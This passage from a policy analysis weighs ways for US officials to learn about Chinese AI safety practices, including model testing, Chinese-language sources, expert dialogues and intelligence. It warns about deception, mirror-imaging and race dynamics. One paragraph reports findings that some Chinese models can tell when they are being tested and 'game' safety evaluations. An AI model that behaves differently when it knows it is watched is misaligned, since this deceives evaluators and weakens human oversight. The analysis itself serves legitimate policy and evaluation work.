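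Information about what China's leaders believe ranks last because the hedge already works fairly well without it, and because leaders who believe in the danger may still be unwilling to make sacrifices. This question and the one about a secret project would both become much more important if Washington and Beijing began negotiating a mutual slowdown.

### Where to look first

Testing downloadable models is the best place to start. It is fairly cheap, it needs no permission from Beijing, and other laboratories can repeat the tests. CAISI could test each important model with and without its safeguards, then measure how easily someone could restore abilities the developer had removed. That would show whether Moonshot's filtering still works once outsiders have the weights.

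Chinese-language sources are also cheap, and American officials probably underuse them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, an English briefing on Chinese documents, describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's internet regulator. The report proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments. The briefing also notes that a state think tank gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority. An American who read only one of these documents would get the wrong impression.

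*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, covers tests by a state-backed institute that publishes most of its results without naming the companies. Those anonymized results could reveal common weaknesses, but not which developers have them.

Unofficial dialogues let experts ask follow-up questions, which they can't do when reading documents. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, and their participants have produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. That work helps with words such as *anquan*, which Americans can easily misunderstand. But the Chinese participants may know little about military projects, and any who do are unlikely to discuss them.

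Official exchanges are slower, but officials can explain what the state requires of companies and whom it has punished. Washington could ask which safety tests companies privately submit to regulators. It could also make conditional offers, which would show more directly than questions whether China is willing to make sacrifices.

Intelligence gathering is the most expensive way to get this information and the riskiest if China discovers it. Agencies should therefore concentrate on what other methods can't reach, especially secret projects and the security of model weights, rather than on summarising published safety policies.

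### Deception, mirror-imaging and late answers

An instrumental China would have reason to interfere with any source that American officials relied on. Even a little success would make the 80 per cent assessment useless. Suppose China could fool the assessment in one of every ten cases where it would otherwise have exposed insincerity. A finding of sincerity would then raise the official's confidence that China is sincere from 50 to only 74 per cent, just below the point where she would change policy.

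Models can mislead evaluators without anyone in Beijing planning it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found signs that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that this ability had risen from near zero to almost the level of American models in a few months. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare a model's behaviour across many of them, but a good result now deserves less confidence than it would have a year ago.

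Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, can lead people to misread even accurate information. An American used to companies publishing their safety tests may think a Chinese company that publishes none is negligent, when it might have reported its tests to a regulator instead. The opposite mistake is to assume that a Chinese official who endorses "AI safety" means what a researcher in San Francisco means by it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies, because the Party's political goals remain central.

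Americans may also assume China is running the same AI race as the US. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. As a precaution, someone who reads Chinese well could write down, before the evidence arrives, what analysts would expect to see in China's own system if each hypothesis were true.

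Good information can also come too late. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, which left little time to fix anything. Fear of a German atomic bomb had helped start the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near having one.

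If each month without a policy loses the official 2 points, it is worth waiting at most five months for perfect information, which gains her 10 points, and about three weeks for the 80 per cent assessment. She can avoid most of this loss by adopting the hedge now and changing it when she learns more.

### Could knowing more speed up the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing more can lead teams to take more risks, which is a reason to be careful about what each country learns. For example, after an American report that China had cut the gap from eight months to three, American companies might cancel safety work to stay ahead, and Chinese developers who read the report might push harder because overtaking looked possible.

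Secrecy also has dangers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Thorbecke, argues that without better information, leaders on each side "will understandably assume the worst" about the other's neglect of safety. If American companies believe China is a month behind, learning that the gap is actually eight months could lead them to slow down.

The value of better information depends largely on what kind the two countries exchange. Details about how laboratories isolate dangerous models could reduce fear without revealing who is ahead. Exact capability scores are more likely to encourage faster development, although American officials need them to judge how much delay is safe. CAISI could give its most sensitive estimates to officials before deciding what to publish, but it would have to warn the public promptly about a dangerous model that anyone could download.

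Even evidence about safety can intensify an AI race, because Americans who learn that a Chinese laboratory is careless may conclude that the United States has to build advanced AI first. The US government could limit this effect by deciding in advance how to respond to such a finding, starting with a private warning to Beijing and an offer to help with containment.
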